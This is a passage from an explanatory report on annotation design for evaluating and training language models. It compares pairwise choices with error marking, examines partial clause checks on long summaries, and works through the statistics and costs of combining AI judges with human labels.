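| Agreement, Chinese to English (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Pairs of systems separated | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

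Song and colleagues estimate that the plain choice costs about a third less than MQM, yet it separated the most systems. All three formats agreed on the order of nine of the ten pairs, and the plain choice's result for the tenth was not significant. They still consider the plain choice weaker at detecting subtle differences, because it produced the most ties. But these results give little reason to pay for error marks when the goal is to find the better system.

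Seeing two translations together improved the annotators' error marks. When both translations contained the same error, annotators were more likely to mark it in the same place. This consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. In Chinese to English, annotators also found accuracy errors that they had missed when they saw one translation at a time. Some of the improvement could be due to experience, because the annotators had done the one-at-a-time task a year earlier.

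### Checking part of a long text

Longer outputs take longer to mark, so annotators might check only part of each one. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on summaries of about 200 words. Annotators either rated how faithful the whole summary was to its source or judged whether each clause was faithful. *LongEval* averaged the clause judgements into a score.

Judging summaries clause by clause reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 for stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles. It did not change the ranking of the systems.

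When annotators judged a random half of the clauses, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all the clauses, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. For biomedical summaries, when they judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the clause scores were less consistent than ratings of whole summaries.

Checking half the clauses takes more than half the time, because annotators must still read the source. In a related test, annotators typically took 41 seconds per clause overall, but 116 seconds for each of the first five. If a summary had 20 clauses and each one after the first five took 41 seconds, checking all of them would take about 20 minutes and checking half would take about 13. Partial marks can still train a reward model, as long as training treats unchecked clauses as unlabelled instead of correct.

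### What AI annotators change

An AI judge can answer each question in a separate request, so a developer can ask about many dimensions without paying a person to read the output again. Separate requests also halved the typical halo in Sunkavalli's essay experiment. But the answers may still share errors, especially if the judge misreads the output or overlooks a component.

Suppose a developer averages $K$ judgements, each with error variance $s^2$, and every two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is

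$$s^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

If the correlation between judgements is 0.5, ten of them are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth no more than 2. So a different judge or a human check may be more useful than asking the same judge another question.

AI error marks can be hard to evaluate. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares language models' error marks with those of professional translators. It uses only one translator per language, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the translator was wrong. Human marks can also be inconsistent, and Kocmi and colleagues' experts often disagreed even with their own earlier marks.

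Developers can also combine the two sources by having an AI judge label every output, having people label a random sample, and using that sample to correct the AI's average. If AI labels are essentially free and have a correlation of $r$ with human ones, this standard method from survey statistics needs only $1-r^2$ times as many human labels as using human labels alone for the same precision. A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% of the human labels, while 0.36, the best result for image-text consistency in Chen and colleagues' INTERMT benchmark, saves only 13%. The method corrects averages, such as how often one system's pictures beat another's, but not the individual labels that train a reward model.

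Another way to save money is to choose the format for each pair. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists matching formats to tasks and budgets as an underexplored problem. One simple rule would be to ask for an overall choice first, and ask about separate dimensions only if the annotator is undecided. But an annotator who overlooks the reversed lock gates could choose without hesitation, so a developer would still need to send some randomly chosen pairs for a full check.

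### Spending $1,000 on the canal answers

Suppose a developer has $1,000 and pays annotators $18 an hour, within the range that Krishna and colleagues paid. This buys 200,000 seconds of work. An annotator takes five minutes to study both canal answers and 30 seconds to answer each question. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the developer spends the whole budget on this one pair and every question has the same weight and slope.

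| Plan | Labels | Standard error of the overall gap | Standard error of the picture gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 606 | 0.08 | Cannot be estimated |
| Three questions in one sitting | 1,539 | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.11 |
| One question each to different annotators | 606 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Asking three questions in one sitting takes only 18% longer than asking one, because the annotator has already studied the outputs. The lower end of the range for the overall gap assumes that an annotator's three answers are independent, and the upper end assumes the strongest correlation that the three win rates allow. The overall question did better for this pair in the earlier comparison, which used equal numbers of labels. When developers pay for time instead of labels, the separate questions do at least about as well, and they also estimate each gap.

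Halo effects are the main risk of asking annotators all the questions at once. If every answer had the 30% halo of the earlier example, the estimated picture gap would shrink from −1.5 to −0.97. That shift is more than four times the standard error, and more labels would not reduce it. The estimate of the overall gap would still be correct, because the errors on the three dimensions cancel when their weights are equal. Using different annotators for each question should reduce the halo, but the estimates would be less precise.

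The result changes for short outputs. If reading takes five seconds and each question takes another five, asking three questions takes twice as long as asking one. The single overall question then gives the more precise estimate of the overall gap.

### When a plain comparison is enough

A plain comparison is usually the best choice if the developer needs only an overall ranking, the outputs are quick to read, and training should follow the annotators' priorities. It also works well if one quality dominates. When a quality has 90% of the weight and annotators are about equally likely to prefer either output, a holistic label provides about 81% as much information about that quality as a direct question. Separate questions about minor qualities would then add little.

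Separate labels are more valuable when the dimensions conflict, as they do in the canal answers. But they are worth collecting only if training applies each label to the part it concerns, instead of adding up the scores first.

When a long text has a few serious errors, marking them is often worth the effort because the annotator has to read everything anyway. Marks are less useful for a general fault, such as an explanation pitched at the wrong level, because the fault isn't in any particular sentence. A few judgements of magnitude are worth adding when some errors are far more harmful than others, even if most pairs get only a binary label.

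Separate labels also remain useful when the developer's priorities change. Suppose the developer later decides that pictures matter most, and gives them a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 each for text and audio. The weighted gap between the canal answers changes from +0.27 to −0.44, so B becomes the better answer. The developer can calculate this from the separate gaps without paying for new labels.
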